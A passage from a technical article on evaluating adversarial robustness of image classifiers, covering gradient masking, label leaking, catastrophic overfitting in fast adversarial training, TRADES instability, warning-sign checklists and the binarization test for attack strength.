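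Suppose the attacker may change one input by any δ between −1 and 1, and the margin loss is 2δ − 1. FGSM follows the slope at δ = 0 to δ = 1, where the loss is 1 and the model answers wrongly. Training could make the network robust by flattening the line to, for example, 0.5δ − 1, which is negative for every allowed δ. But it could also keep the steep line and add a small kink, so that the loss falls from −0.9 at δ = −0.05 to −1.1 at δ = 0.05 and rejoins the line at δ = ±0.1. The slope at the original image is now −2, so FGSM goes to δ = −1, where the loss is −3 and the model is more confident in the right answer than it was on the original image. The adversarial example at δ = 1 still exists.

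### Label leaking

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained Inception v3, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. In each batch of 32 images, they replaced 16 with versions altered by a one-step attack, each with a random budget of up to 16/255. When they used FGSM for both training and testing, the network correctly classified 76.6% of unaltered images and 88.7% of images attacked with a budget of 8/255. An attacker can always leave an image unaltered, so true robust accuracy could not have been above 76.6%.

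Kurakin and colleagues named the effect label leaking. FGSM needs the correct label to compute its gradient, and they believe its changes are so simple and predictable that the network learns to infer the label from them. The effect disappeared when the attack took many steps or did not use the correct label. They therefore recommended one-step attacks that don't use the correct label, such as a step towards the class the model rates least likely. A network they trained with this attack classified 77.3% of unaltered images correctly, and 73.4% of images altered by the same attack at 8/255.

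Those figures look plausible but are still misleading. In the main experiment with the least-likely-class attack, adversarial training raised accuracy at 8/255 from 27.2% to 74.5%. Repeating the same attack in small steps reduced accuracy to 3.0%, compared with 1.8% for a network without adversarial training. Switching to the least-likely-class attack had removed the impossible result but had not made the network robust.

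Label leaking can also be too small to notice. Kurakin and colleagues re-examined the MNIST classifier from the original FGSM paper and found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images at a budget of 0.3, but the attack caused so many other errors that accuracy still fell.

*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) questions the explanation, reporting label leaking even when the attack did not use true labels. It suggests that at some budgets a step along the gradient lowers the loss, as in the example with the kink. An attack that uses the model's own prediction will often use the correct label anyway, so this observation does not rule out the original explanation. But a misleading gradient would also explain the failure against small steps, which label leaking alone does not.

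### Curved loss surfaces

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues looked for misleading gradients in the Inception v3 network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained with the one-step least-likely-class attack. On 1,000 test images, the one-step attack achieved 19% of an iterative attack's loss on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained network.

The gradients here were larger than in the ordinary network, with an average norm of 0.17 compared with 0.10, whereas defensive distillation had made them vanish. But they pointed in directions unhelpful to an attacker. The cosine similarity between the changes chosen by one-step and multi-step attacks fell from 0.13 to 0.02, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. Plots of the loss showed sharp curves close to the original image.

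The table gives measured robust accuracy at a budget of 16/256 on 10,000 test images.

| Attack | Ordinary Inception v3 | Adversarially trained Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 30.4% | 73.4% |
| One gradient step, computed on another network (Inception v4) | 56.2% | 63.7% |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 20.0% | 35.2% |
| Two gradient steps | 13.7% | 41.7% |

The transfer attack was much weaker than the white-box attack on the ordinary network but stronger on the adversarially trained one, which is a sign of gradient masking. Adding a random step before the gradient step cut accuracy by a further 28 points, because it moved the image out of the curved region before the attack computed the gradient.

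On the adversarially trained network, a random step followed by a gradient step also beat two gradient steps. The toy example shows how this can happen. A random jump to δ = 0.5 or δ = −0.5 leaves the kink, and a gradient step of 0.5 from there reaches the adversarial example half the time, while two gradient steps of 0.5 go to −0.5 and back to 0.

Adversarial training also made the attack produce weaker images, which is different from teaching the network to resist them. An undefended Inception v4 misclassified 39.2% of the images computed on the ordinary Inception v3, but only 31.1% of those computed on the adversarially trained Inception v3.

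Adding the random step to the training attack was not enough. When Tramèr and colleagues tried it on MNIST, the network scored over 90% against the attack it had trained on but 18.0% against 20 steps of PGD. They instead proposed ensemble adversarial training, which takes some of the training images from attacks on other networks. Those networks' parameters stay fixed, so the network in training can't make the attacks weaker.

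With three fixed networks, the one-step attack's loss recovered to 18% of the iterative attack's. Accuracy under the worst of 20 transfer attacks rose from 59.2% to 66.6%. However, the new networks did about as badly as before against white-box attacks with several steps or a random step. The method had reduced gradient masking and improved black-box robustness, but a white-box attacker could still find adversarial examples.

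### Catastrophic overfitting

These failures suggested that one-step attacks were useless for training. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) found that they can work, but that small changes to the attack determine whether they do. They trained networks with the same architecture on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, tested them with 50 steps of PGD from 10 random starts, and averaged the results over three seeds.

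| Attack used in training | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD with 7 steps | 82.5% | 50.7% |

Increasing the training attack's step size from 10/255 to 16/255 reduced accuracy under PGD from 46.1% to zero. The network had no rounding step, detector or other added obstacle to attacks, and its accuracy on unaltered images did not reveal the failure.

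The networks that failed had been fairly robust earlier in training. Then, over a couple of epochs (passes through the training images), they lost all robustness to PGD while improving against FGSM. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting because the network fits the training attack and fails against others. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) shows the same collapse around epoch 13 at the same budget and reports that another one-step attack also causes it. *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022) describes a faster loss, within a few iterations.

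A short training run may end before the collapse. In *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021), the collapse occurred around epoch 30 with FGSM and around epoch 180 with a variant, FAST-FGSM.

The random seed can matter as much as the attack. On MNIST, Wong and colleagues trained ten networks with the random-step attack of Tramèr and colleagues. Robust accuracy averaged 34.6% with a standard deviation of 36.1 points, so a single run could have made the method look effective or useless. When the random starts covered the whole perturbation budget and the step was full-sized, the average rose to 86.2% and the standard deviation fell to 0.75 points.

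Because FGSM is so weak, even the successful networks might have been masking their gradients. Wong and colleagues checked this on small MNIST networks with the exact solver of Tjeng and colleagues. At a budget of 0.1, the solver verified robustness on 96.8% of images for the FGSM-trained network and 96.7% for a PGD-trained one, so the robustness at that budget was real. However, they had trained both networks for a budget of 0.3, where the solver could not finish, and the same check was infeasible for their CIFAR-10 networks.

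Catastrophic overfitting is easy to detect with a simple check. Wong and colleagues ran five steps of PGD on a single batch of training images after each epoch and stopped training when accuracy against this attack suddenly dropped. With this early stopping, a network trained using FGSM attacks that started from the original image kept 38.9% accuracy under the full PGD test instead of 0%.

### Explanations and remedies

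Wong and colleagues think the training images were too uniform. When FGSM starts from the original image, it changes almost every pixel value by exactly ε, up or down, so the network rarely trains on smaller changes. They found that more of PGD's changes were between zero and ε in size when it attacked a collapsed network than when it attacked a robust one.

*Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* connects the collapse with a sudden rise in the loss's non-linearity, which makes FGSM ineffective. This matches what Tramèr and colleagues had found on ImageNet. By contrast, *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018) reports that adversarially trained networks that were robust had less curved loss surfaces than before that training, and that simple attacks worked about as well on them as complex ones.

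Curvature explains why FGSM fails after the collapse, but not what causes the sudden collapse during training. *ZeroGrad* (2021) attributes the collapse to gradient entries close to zero. FGSM uses only the sign of each entry, so even a tiny entry moves its pixel value by the full ε, and a slight change in the network can reverse the direction of that move. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that a collapsed network has almost completely lost the features that several classes share.

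In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare the collapse to a backdoor in which the training attack's changes act as a weak trigger. They propose repairing a collapsed network by fine-tuning it or reinitialising part of it, and preventing the collapse by constraining unusually large weights. These explanations describe different parts of the same event and could all be partly right.

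Most remedies change the training attack or add a penalty to the training loss. *SORA* (2026) reviews methods that add more random noise, penalise abnormal adversarial examples, or adapt the step size during training. Training with several gradient steps is a more direct remedy, but the computation it requires grows in proportion to the number of steps.

### Logit pairing and TRADES

Training against multi-step attacks makes gradient masking harder to learn, but it can still occur. Uesato and colleagues found little sign of masking when they tested a PGD-trained network with SPSA. Training methods that compare a network's outputs before and after the attack have more often turned out to mask gradients.

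Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow proposed adversarial logit pairing in 2018. It penalises differences between a network's logits for an image and its logits for the attacked version. Training can reduce this penalty by making the network stable, but also by making the attack get stuck before it can change the logits much. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye re-evaluated the defence later that year, and Wong and colleagues list it among those that stronger attacks defeated. Mosbach and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in "Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks".

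TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, has a similar term in its loss:

CE(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL( f(x), f(x + δ) )

CE is the cross-entropy on the unaltered image, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The constant β sets the weight of robustness relative to ordinary accuracy.

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained networks on CIFAR-100 at a budget of 8/255, using a ten-step attack. With β = 3, two runs that differed only in their random seed gave these results:

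| Test | Regular run | Unstable run |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 53.6% | 55.9% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 24.4% | 28.7% |
| Square Attack | 24.3% | 12.2% |
| AutoAttack | 20.3% | 10.4% |

Square Attack, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, is a black-box method that uses random search. A researcher who chose between the two networks by their accuracy under PGD would pick the unstable one, even though its accuracy under AutoAttack was about half the other's.

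Li and colleagues counted a run as unstable if accuracy under PGD was at least 8 points higher than under Square Attack. They trained ten networks for each combination of β (1, 3 or 6) and batch size (128, 256 or 512 images). With β = 1, all 30 runs were unstable. With β = 3, all ten runs were unstable at a batch size of 128, seven at 256 and none at 512. With β = 6, one of the 30 runs was unstable. Cutting the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 at β = 3 and a batch size of 128 reduced the number of unstable runs from ten to none.

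To find out when the masking began, they measured how much the attack could still gain after its last step. If g is the gradient at the attacked image x(k), their measure, the first-order stationary condition (FOSC), is

FOSC = ε · ‖g‖₁ − ⟨ x(k) − x, g ⟩

where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the gradient entries' absolute values and the last term multiplies each pixel's change by its slope and adds up the results. In the example with the kink, FOSC is 0 at the adversarial example, δ = 1, and 4 at δ = −1, where FGSM ends up. A low value doesn't prove that the attack found the maximum, because a lower peak can also give zero.

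In one unstable run, FOSC rose sharply at epoch 102 while accuracy under PGD barely changed. In some later epochs, the network classified attacked training images better than unaltered ones, much as in label leaking. The gradient of the KL term spiked at the start of the instability, while that of the cross-entropy term stayed fairly steady. Li and colleagues conclude that pulling the outputs on attacked and unaltered images together made the network overfit to the training attack, leaving a jagged loss surface that makes gradient attacks less effective.

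Some runs recovered on their own after a large training update. Li and colleagues imitated this by adding Gaussian noise to the first ten batches of an epoch whenever FOSC had been too high in the previous epoch. They also excluded saved versions of the network with a high FOSC from selection. On seeds that had produced unstable runs, average accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 12.9% to 20.0%, and the accuracy gap between PGD and AutoAttack shrank from 14.7 points to 4.5. Regular runs averaged 20.1%, with a gap of 4.3 points.

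The problem was much rarer on CIFAR-10, where one of six runs was unstable at β = 1 and none at β = 3 or 6. All the experiments used ResNet-18, so these counts may not hold for larger networks. The results give little reason to distrust TRADES results on CIFAR-10 with a high β, but a PGD figure for a CIFAR-100 network trained with a low β should be checked with a black-box attack.

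## Warning signs and checklists, and what they miss

In 2018, Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of gradient masking. One is a black-box attack that beats PGD, as Square Attack did on the unstable TRADES networks. All five are easy to check because testers can compare attacks or budgets without knowing the true robust accuracy. Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might not cover every case, but many designers have used it as a test that a defence can pass.

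### The five signs

Each sign is a result that could not occur if the attack always found the worst allowed image.

If a one-step attack fools the model on more images than an iterative attack does, the iterative attack is probably stuck at a poor local maximum of the loss. An attacker with many steps could take the same single large step and continue from there, so extra steps should never lower the success rate.

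A black-box attack should not beat a white-box attack, because an attacker with full access can ignore the extra information and run the black-box attack. When it does, the usual reason is that the black-box attack doesn't use the defended model's gradient. Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing the two attacks on each image, then looking for what the images broken only by the black-box attack have in common.

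With an unlimited budget, an attack should succeed on every image, since the attacker can replace a photograph of a panda with one of a gibbon. At an L∞ budget of 0.5, the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. A deterministic model gives that grey image a single label, so its true robust accuracy is at most 10% if there are ten equally common classes. For L2 attacks on MNIST, Carlini and colleagues note that the median distance from a digit to the most similar image of a different digit is less than 9, so no defence can correctly claim a larger median distance.

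Random sampling should not find adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss. Random changes mostly cancel out, so if they succeed where a gradient attack fails, the attack is not working properly. Athalye and colleagues suggest testing 100,000 or more random points within the budget. Carlini and colleagues suggest testing a few hundred thousand for each of about 100 images, starting far from the original image and moving closer after each success.

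Finally, an attack's success rate should grow with the budget, because every change allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255. In practice, attacks start afresh at each budget, so success can dip slightly. In *When Normalization Selects the Sign* (2026), an audit of networks with a quantum attention component, PGD's loss rose steadily with the budget in only 35 of 40 distinct runs. The audit's published curves carry over the best result from smaller budgets. This is legitimate because those images are still within the limit, but it prevents the curves from dipping even when the search is faulty.

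### A curve that passes and one that fails

Several of these signs are easiest to see together in a plot of accuracy against the perturbation budget. This table gives invented accuracies, in per cent, for two CIFAR-10 models. Suppose that random sampling around model A's images finds no adversarial examples that PGD missed.

| L∞ budget | A: FGSM | A: PGD | A: black-box | B: FGSM | B: PGD | B: black-box |
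|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 4/255 | 71 | 68 | 70 | 74 | 79 | 68 |
| 8/255 | 56 | 47 | 51 | 58 | 71 | 41 |
| 16/255 | 34 | 15 | 22 | 43 | 66 | 14 |
| 128/255 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 35 | 69 | 0 |

Model A passes. PGD is the strongest attack at every budget, and its accuracy falls steadily to zero.

Model B's 69% under PGD at 128/255 is impossible, because that budget is just over 0.5 and true accuracy there is at most 10%. Accuracy also rises from 66% to 69% as the budget grows, and both FGSM and the black-box attack reduce accuracy more than PGD does. FGSM works fairly well, so the gradient at the original image must point roughly uphill, and PGD must go wrong in later steps. If the gradient were zero, FGSM would leave the images unchanged and its column would stay at 90%. A likely cause is a jagged loss surface, on which one large step jumps over the small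 peaks that trap short steps. The tester could try larger steps or average the slope over random perturbations, as Tramèr and colleagues did against k-Winners-Take-All. Until then, the table supports a robust accuracy of at most 41% at 8/255, not 71%.

A designer who ran only PGD and stopped at a perturbation size of 16/255 would have seen accuracies of 90%, 79%, 71% and 66%, which looks like a good defence. Carlini and colleagues therefore advise increasing the perturbation size until the attack succeeds on every image.

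### Replacing the gradient with noise

In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) found a real curve much flatter than model B's. They tested defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it, to try to remove the attacker's changes. One defence put Hyperprior, a neural network trained to compress images, in front of a standard ImageNet classifier. To check whether the gradient through Hyperprior was useful, they replaced that gradient with a random vector and ran 400 steps of PGD again.

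| L∞ budget | Accuracy with the real gradient | Accuracy with a random vector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.2% | 79.2% |
| 2/255 | 79.1% | 79.1% |
| 4/255 | 78.9% | 79.2% |
| 8/255 | 79.2% | 78.7% |
| 16/255 | 77.8% | 76.6% |

Searching with the real gradient worked no better than searching with noise. That does not prove gradient masking, since both searches would also fail on a perfectly robust model. But an attack that ignored the compression and targeted only the classifier reduced accuracy to 48.8% at 4/255. Räber and colleagues then trained another network to imitate Hyperprior and used its gradient in a BPDA attack, which reduced accuracy to 1.0%.

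If the real gradient works better than noise, it carries some information, but it may not carry enough to find most adversarial examples.

### The 2019 checklist

Carlini and colleagues' checklist has about 25 items, each of which would have exposed a flaw in several evaluations they knew of. The first item is a warning not to follow the list mindlessly. The items they consider most serious include stating a threat model, attacking the complete defence adaptively, reporting accuracy on unaltered images, releasing the code and trained model, and plotting accuracy against the perturbation budget.

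Other checklist items depend on the defence. If it is randomised, the tester should average over the randomness. If it combines several parts, the tester should remove some and attack what remains, in case a part that was never meant to provide security is blocking the attack. Testers should also try both targeted and untargeted attacks, because sometimes only one works. An untargeted attack is easier in theory, but lowering the correct class's score and raising a wrong class's score are different searches.

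Carlini and colleagues also recommend checking that the attack has converged by plotting its success against the number of steps, then doubling the steps to see whether the result changes. On CIFAR-10 or ImageNet at 8/255, white-box attacks generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, though researchers have sometimes needed a million. Black-box attacks may need more than 100,000 queries. Ten random starts are a sensible minimum.

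The compression study shows why the number of steps matters. CRDR is a compression model that can produce especially realistic reconstructions. At 8/255, the high-realism version's accuracy fell from 24.4% after 10 steps of PGD to 10.9% after 50, 8.9% after 100, 7.5% after 200 and 6.5% after 400. By the doubling test, even 400 steps were not quite enough, yet most of the paper's attacks used 10.

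Räber and colleagues argue that CRDR's remaining robustness is genuine because its accuracy falls almost to zero at larger perturbation budgets. This drop rules out a complete failure of the attack. But an attack that succeeds at 16/255 may still miss adversarial examples at 4/255, where CRDR kept 19.2% accuracy.

Researchers also interpret the effect of more attack steps in opposite ways. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) lists rising attack success with more iterations as a property of sound gradients. *MemLoss* (2025), which proposes a form of adversarial training, cites accuracy that barely falls with more steps and restarts as evidence against gradient obfuscation. Both can be right, because a working attack should improve quickly and then level off. A broken attack can be level from the start, as Hyperprior's was, so a plateau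 is reassuring only if accuracy fell substantially first. *MemLoss* also reports results under AutoAttack, so it does not rely on the plateau alone.

Carlini and colleagues call the checklist items "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. They expect that some completely ineffective defences would satisfy all of them. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues was one of the strongest defences known in 2019, yet it did not satisfy every item. Athalye and colleagues do, however, credit its evaluation with checking all five warning signs.

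### Plots of the loss surface

A list of symptoms doesn't explain what is wrong with the gradient. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) criticises checklists as opaque for this reason and proposes numerical measures of masking. Researchers also plot the loss around an image directly. In the plots of Li and colleagues, the height at each point is

h(a, b) = L( x + a·r₁ + b·r₂ )

where r₁ is the sign of the gradient at the original image and r₂ is a list of random +1s and −1s. The surface was smooth for a regular TRADES network and very rugged for an unstable one. Räber and colleagues measured the ruggedness by the standard deviation of the heights. It was 0.05 for the classifier alone, 0.33 for CRDR with low realism and 0.32 with high realism. They conclude that CRDR masks gradients to some extent but that realism doesn't make it worse.

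Such a plot covers only two dimensions, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. It can also be misleadingly smooth. If the gradient has rounded to zero, r₁ is all zeros, so moving along it changes nothing and the plot is flat in that direction, as it would be for an extremely robust model.

### The stationarity measure

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, introduced FOSC, the measure that Li and colleagues used to find when masking began. It is the most the attacker could still gain if the loss were exactly linear from the attacked image x(k), with gradient g:

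FOSC = max over allowed x′ of ⟨ x′ − x(k), g ⟩

Under an L∞ budget, each pixel value can move independently, so the best x′ moves every value by the full ε from the original in the direction of its slope's sign. Substituting that image gives the formula that Li and colleagues used, which can also be written as

FOSC = Σ |gᵢ| · (the distance value i can still move uphill)

Suppose ε is 0.03 and an image has two pixel values, for which the loss has slopes 2 and −1. The attack has raised the first value by 0.03, so it can't raise it further. It has raised the second by 0.01, but lowering that value would increase the loss, and it can still be lowered by 0.04. FOSC is therefore 2 × 0 + 1 × 0.04 = 0.04.

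Wang and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with ten steps of PGD and sorted the attacked images into 20 groups by their FOSC. The network was less accurate on groups with lower FOSC, so FOSC tracks how well the attack worked on an ordinary robust network.

Each term in the sum is a slope times a distance, so FOSC is zero if every value has moved as far as it can, but also if every slope is zero. The panda classifier whose logits were 100 times too large has a cross-entropy gradient that rounds to zero, so its FOSC is already zero on the unaltered image. FOSC can therefore expose gradients that point the wrong way, as in TRADES, but it gives a perfect score when the gradients are zero. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) describes a similar failure in CLEVER, a score that uses gradients to estimate the distance to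 the nearest adversarial example.

A tester can cover this blind spot by checking the gradient's size. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, flag any image whose gradient is zero or can't be computed. They also flag attacks that are still improving noticeably in their last ten steps and attacks that fail even with no limit on how much they can change the image. Another check exposed a bug in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries. The code returned the last image even if an earlier one had fooled the model.

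Li and colleagues also measured how well the gradients at different steps of the attack align, and treated poor alignment as a sign of masking. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, reports results suggesting that this sign may mislead. Durgule adversarially trained two small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, one at a budget of 0.1 and the other at 0.2. Under PGD at 0.1, they kept 73.0% and 75.3% accuracy. At the start of the attack, the cosine similarity between successive gradients averaged 0.76 for the first network and 0.20 for the second. Poor alignment would suggest more masking in the second network, but at a budget of 0.2 it kept 68.2% accuracy, while the first kept 8.4%. Durgule used only PGD, so some of the 68.2% could be due to masking.

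Durgule also stresses that the two networks had similar loss curves during the attack, ending at 0.39 and 0.44, even though their accuracies differed by 60 points at a budget of 0.2. But Durgule recorded those curves at a budget of 0.1, where the accuracies nearly agree, so the similarity is less surprising.

### A masked defence that passed the five signs

Parametric noise injection adds random noise to a network's weights or intermediate values every time it runs:

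ṽᵢ = vᵢ + αᵢ · η, with η drawn from a normal distribution

The defence proposed in *Parametric Noise Injection* (2018) adds noise η, whose standard deviation matches the spread of the values in the layer, and adversarial training sets the noise's scale αᵢ along with the weights. The paper has a table with a tick for each of the five warning signs, meaning that the sign was absent. On CIFAR-10, PGD beat both FGSM and a transfer attack, and accuracy fell to zero as the perturbation budget grew. The designers ticked the random sampling check without running it, arguing that gradient attacks found adversarial examples at larger budgets. But that doesn't show that those attacks found every adversarial example within the smaller budget the defence was meant for.

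Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, tested the defence on ImageNet. They trained a ResNet-50 on 100 classes and fine-tuned DeiT-S, a transformer, on all 1,000, with and without the noise. They attacked every network with ten steps of PGD from five random starts, then attacked the noisy networks again with EOT, which averaged the gradient at each step over several draws of the noise (25 for the ResNet and 5 for the transformer). The table shows robust accuracy for weight noise with one scale per layer.

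| Network and budget | No noise, PGD | Noise, PGD | Noise, PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 2/255 | 65.4% | 70.3% | 62.7% |
| ResNet-50, 4/255 | 50.9% | 60.6% | 44.5% |
| DeiT-S, 2/255 | 42.3% | 44.8% | 40.6% |
| DeiT-S, 4/255 | 27.2% | 31.1% | 25.9% |

In every row, noise seemed to improve robustness until the attack averaged over it, and then the noisy network did worse than the plain one. The other 12 noisy networks followed the same pattern. The comparison is fair because averaging over noise can't strengthen an attack on a network that has none.

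The counterexample is slightly less complete than Popovic and colleagues suggest. They took the five passing results from the original paper, which tested different networks on CIFAR-10 and did no random sampling. Nobody has shown a single network that passed all five checks and then failed under EOT. Still, PGD beat FGSM on all of Popovic and colleagues' networks, and there is good reason to expect the remaining checks to miss this fault too.

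The noise weakens PGD's search, but the gradient still points roughly toward higher loss, so PGD gains from extra steps and succeeds completely when the budget is large. Comparing it with black-box attacks doesn't help much either, because the same noise affects gradient-free attacks, and Carlini and colleagues warn that these do badly on randomized models. Any white-box attack passes this check if the black-box attack is weak enough. *Fluently Lying* (2026), for example, cites the failure of transfer attacks on an object detector as evidence against masking, but leaves attacks that query the detector for future work.

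Testers following the 2019 checklist would have caught the problem with parametric noise injection, because the checklist includes averaging over a defence's randomness. The original paper also contained a clue, since its ResNet-20's accuracy under PGD fell from 45.9% to 31.5% when the designers switched the noise off at test time. Ordinary adversarial training gave 39.1%. Training with noise seems to have produced a weaker network, which the noise then protected from PGD.

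### What a pass is worth

Suppose that half of all evaluations are unsound, and that a check passes 99% of sound evaluations and 60% of unsound ones. Failing the check lowers the chance that an evaluation is sound from 50% to about 2%, but passing raises it only to 62%. Passing five independent checks like this would raise it to 92%. But the checks aren't independent, because they can all miss the same fault, such as injected noise. If the five always agreed, passing all of them would still leave the chance at 62%.

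Passing a check is even weaker evidence if designers adjust the attack until it passes. Someone who notices FGSM beating PGD might tune PGD until it does slightly better, which removes the warning but not necessarily its cause. Pintor and colleagues compare their indicators to software tests, which can find known kinds of bugs but can't show that a program has none.

A failed check means the evaluation is unreliable, but the model may still be robust. For instance, after Mahmood and colleagues repaired the attack on a ballot classifier with zero gradients, the classifier proved almost as robust at 16/255 as it had first appeared. The right response to a failed check is to repair the attack and measure again.

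*When Normalization Selects the Sign* uses its checks as conditions that can block a claim of robustness. PGD must succeed at a very large budget, reach a loss at least as high as SPSA's, and beat a random change, and its loss must not fall as the budget grows. All 50 combinations of model and random seed passed, but each was checked on only one image, so the audit could easily miss masking that affects only some images.

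## Controlled tests of the attack itself

The warning signs rely on comparing attack results with one another because nobody knows which images have an adversarial example within the budget for the network under test. Exact solvers can determine this, but only for small networks. For a large network, a tester can make a modified copy in which every image is certain to have an adversarial example within the budget, then run the original attack on the copy. If the attack misses any of these examples, its failure on the original network is poor evidence of robustness.

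Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) built the binarization test on this idea in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. They compare a claim of robustness to a theorem and its evaluation to a proof. Mathematicians can reject a proof by pointing to a faulty line, but critics of a defence have usually had to break the defence itself. With a planted example, a critic can show that an evaluation is too weak without first inventing a stronger attack.

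### Planting the example

The last layer of a standard classifier computes the logits as weighted sums of the numbers it receives. Everything before it is a feature extractor F, which turns an image into those numbers. The tester keeps F, so any obstacle to the attack inside it stays in place, and replaces the last layer. For each test image x, the steps are:

1. Draw 999 random images within the budget, all at least 5% short of its edge. Together with x, these are the inner points.
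2. Draw one random image on the edge of the budget. Under an L∞ budget, Zimmermann and colleagues use a corner, where every pixel value has moved up or down by the full ε.
3. Train a new last layer with two classes, so that h(x) = w · F(x) + b is negative for all the inner points and positive for the corner image. If no such layer exists, skip x.
4. Run the original attack on the new network, starting from x. It succeeds if it finds any image within the budget for which h is positive.

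The corner image is an adversarial example by construction, because it lies within the budget and the new network gives it a different label from x. The attack doesn't have to find that exact image. The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds. Zimmermann and colleagues require a score of at least 0.95. They used 512 CIFAR-10 images for each defence, mostly at a budget of 8/255.

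They also rescale the new layer so that its logits cover about the same range as the original layer's. Very large logits can make an attack fail, as they did in defensive distillation, and the test would miss this problem if the new layer's logits were moderate.

### Setting the difficulty

A high score means little if even a crude search would have succeeded. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore also try random search, sampling 200 points from inside the perturbation budget and 200 from its corners. If random search often succeeds, the test doesn't separate strong attacks from weak ones.

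A simple case shows why random search should fail where a gradient attack succeeds. Suppose the features are the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image, and the new layer adds 1 for each value that has moved by ε in the same direction as in the planted image and subtracts 1 for each that has moved by ε the other way. The planted image scores 3,072. Moving every value by ε in a random direction gets about half the directions right, so the score is typically within about 55 of zero. The gradient gives the right direction for every value, so PGD can easily reach the planted image.

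The tester can make the test harder by adding inner points, because the new layer then has to label more of the allowed region like x, or easier by adding planted images. The tester can also change b, which moves the decision boundary between the inner points and the planted image. Zimmermann and colleagues usually placed it 99.9% of the way from the nearest inner point to the planted image. In the simple case, the best of the 1,000 inner points would score about 100, so the boundary would be at about 3,069. A corner could then have at most one of its 3,072 directions wrong and still cross the boundary.

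On a defence that restricts a network's intermediate features, moving the boundary closer to the planted image made the test hard enough to separate the best attack from the weaker ones. The original PGD evaluation gave the defence 32.32% robust accuracy, APGD lowered that to 8.16%, and FAB, an attack that looks for the nearest adversarial example, lowered it to 0.71%. As the boundary moved closer, PGD, APGD and random search succeeded less often in the test, while FAB still found an adversarial example every time.

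A test can also be so hard that even an attack strong enough for the original network fails. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest settings and easing them until the attack scores close to 1, then comparing that score with random search's score at the same settings. However, a designer can keep easing the test until a weak attack passes, and Zimmermann and colleagues don't specify by how much the attack must outperform random search.

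### Results on thirteen defences

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defences, some of which Tramèr and colleagues had also attacked. Earlier work had broken eleven of the thirteen, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. For each defence, they tested the designers' original attack and a stronger one that had lowered the defence's accuracy by at least 12 points.

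| Original attack | Stronger attack | Defences |
|---|---|---|
| fails | passes | k-Winners-Take-All, thermometer encoding, error-correcting codes, class prototypes, teacher-guided training, the Odds detector, ML-LOO |
| fails | fails | restricted features, mixup inference, adversarial interpolation, honeypots |
| passes | passes | EMPIR, feature scattering |

The original attacks failed the test on eleven of the thirteen defenses. According to the paper's abstract, stronger attacks pass it, but this is true for only seven of those eleven.

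The lowest published score is for teacher-guided training, a 2021 defence by Sarkar and colleagues that nobody had broken before. The original attack found an adversarial example for only 4% of the images, although every image had one. Zimmermann and colleagues then found a mistake in how the code handled batch normalisation, which rescales a network's intermediate values using running averages. The code kept updating those averages during the evaluation, so the network changed while the attack was searching. After they froze the averages and increased PGD from 20 steps to 75, the score rose from 0.04 to 1.0, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less.

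This is the test's most convincing result, because the low score came before anyone knew of the fault. Most of the other cases only show that the test would have flagged evaluations already known to be bad.

### Testing attacks on detectors

If the defence includes a detector, the planted image must evade it as well as fool the classifier. The tester samples corner images until one goes undetected. Some attacks, such as logit matching, also need an example of the target class that the detector doesn't flag, so that they can imitate it. The tester supplies such images from outside the perturbation budget and trains the new layer to give them the same label as the planted image.

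The detector stays unchanged. Its designers tuned it for the original classifier, so it may flag almost nothing that attacks on the two-class network produce, in which case an attack that ignored the detector would pass. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore add an inverted test, in which the tester plants an image that the detector flags and the attack has to find a flagged image. An attack that ignores the detector is unlikely to do well on both versions.

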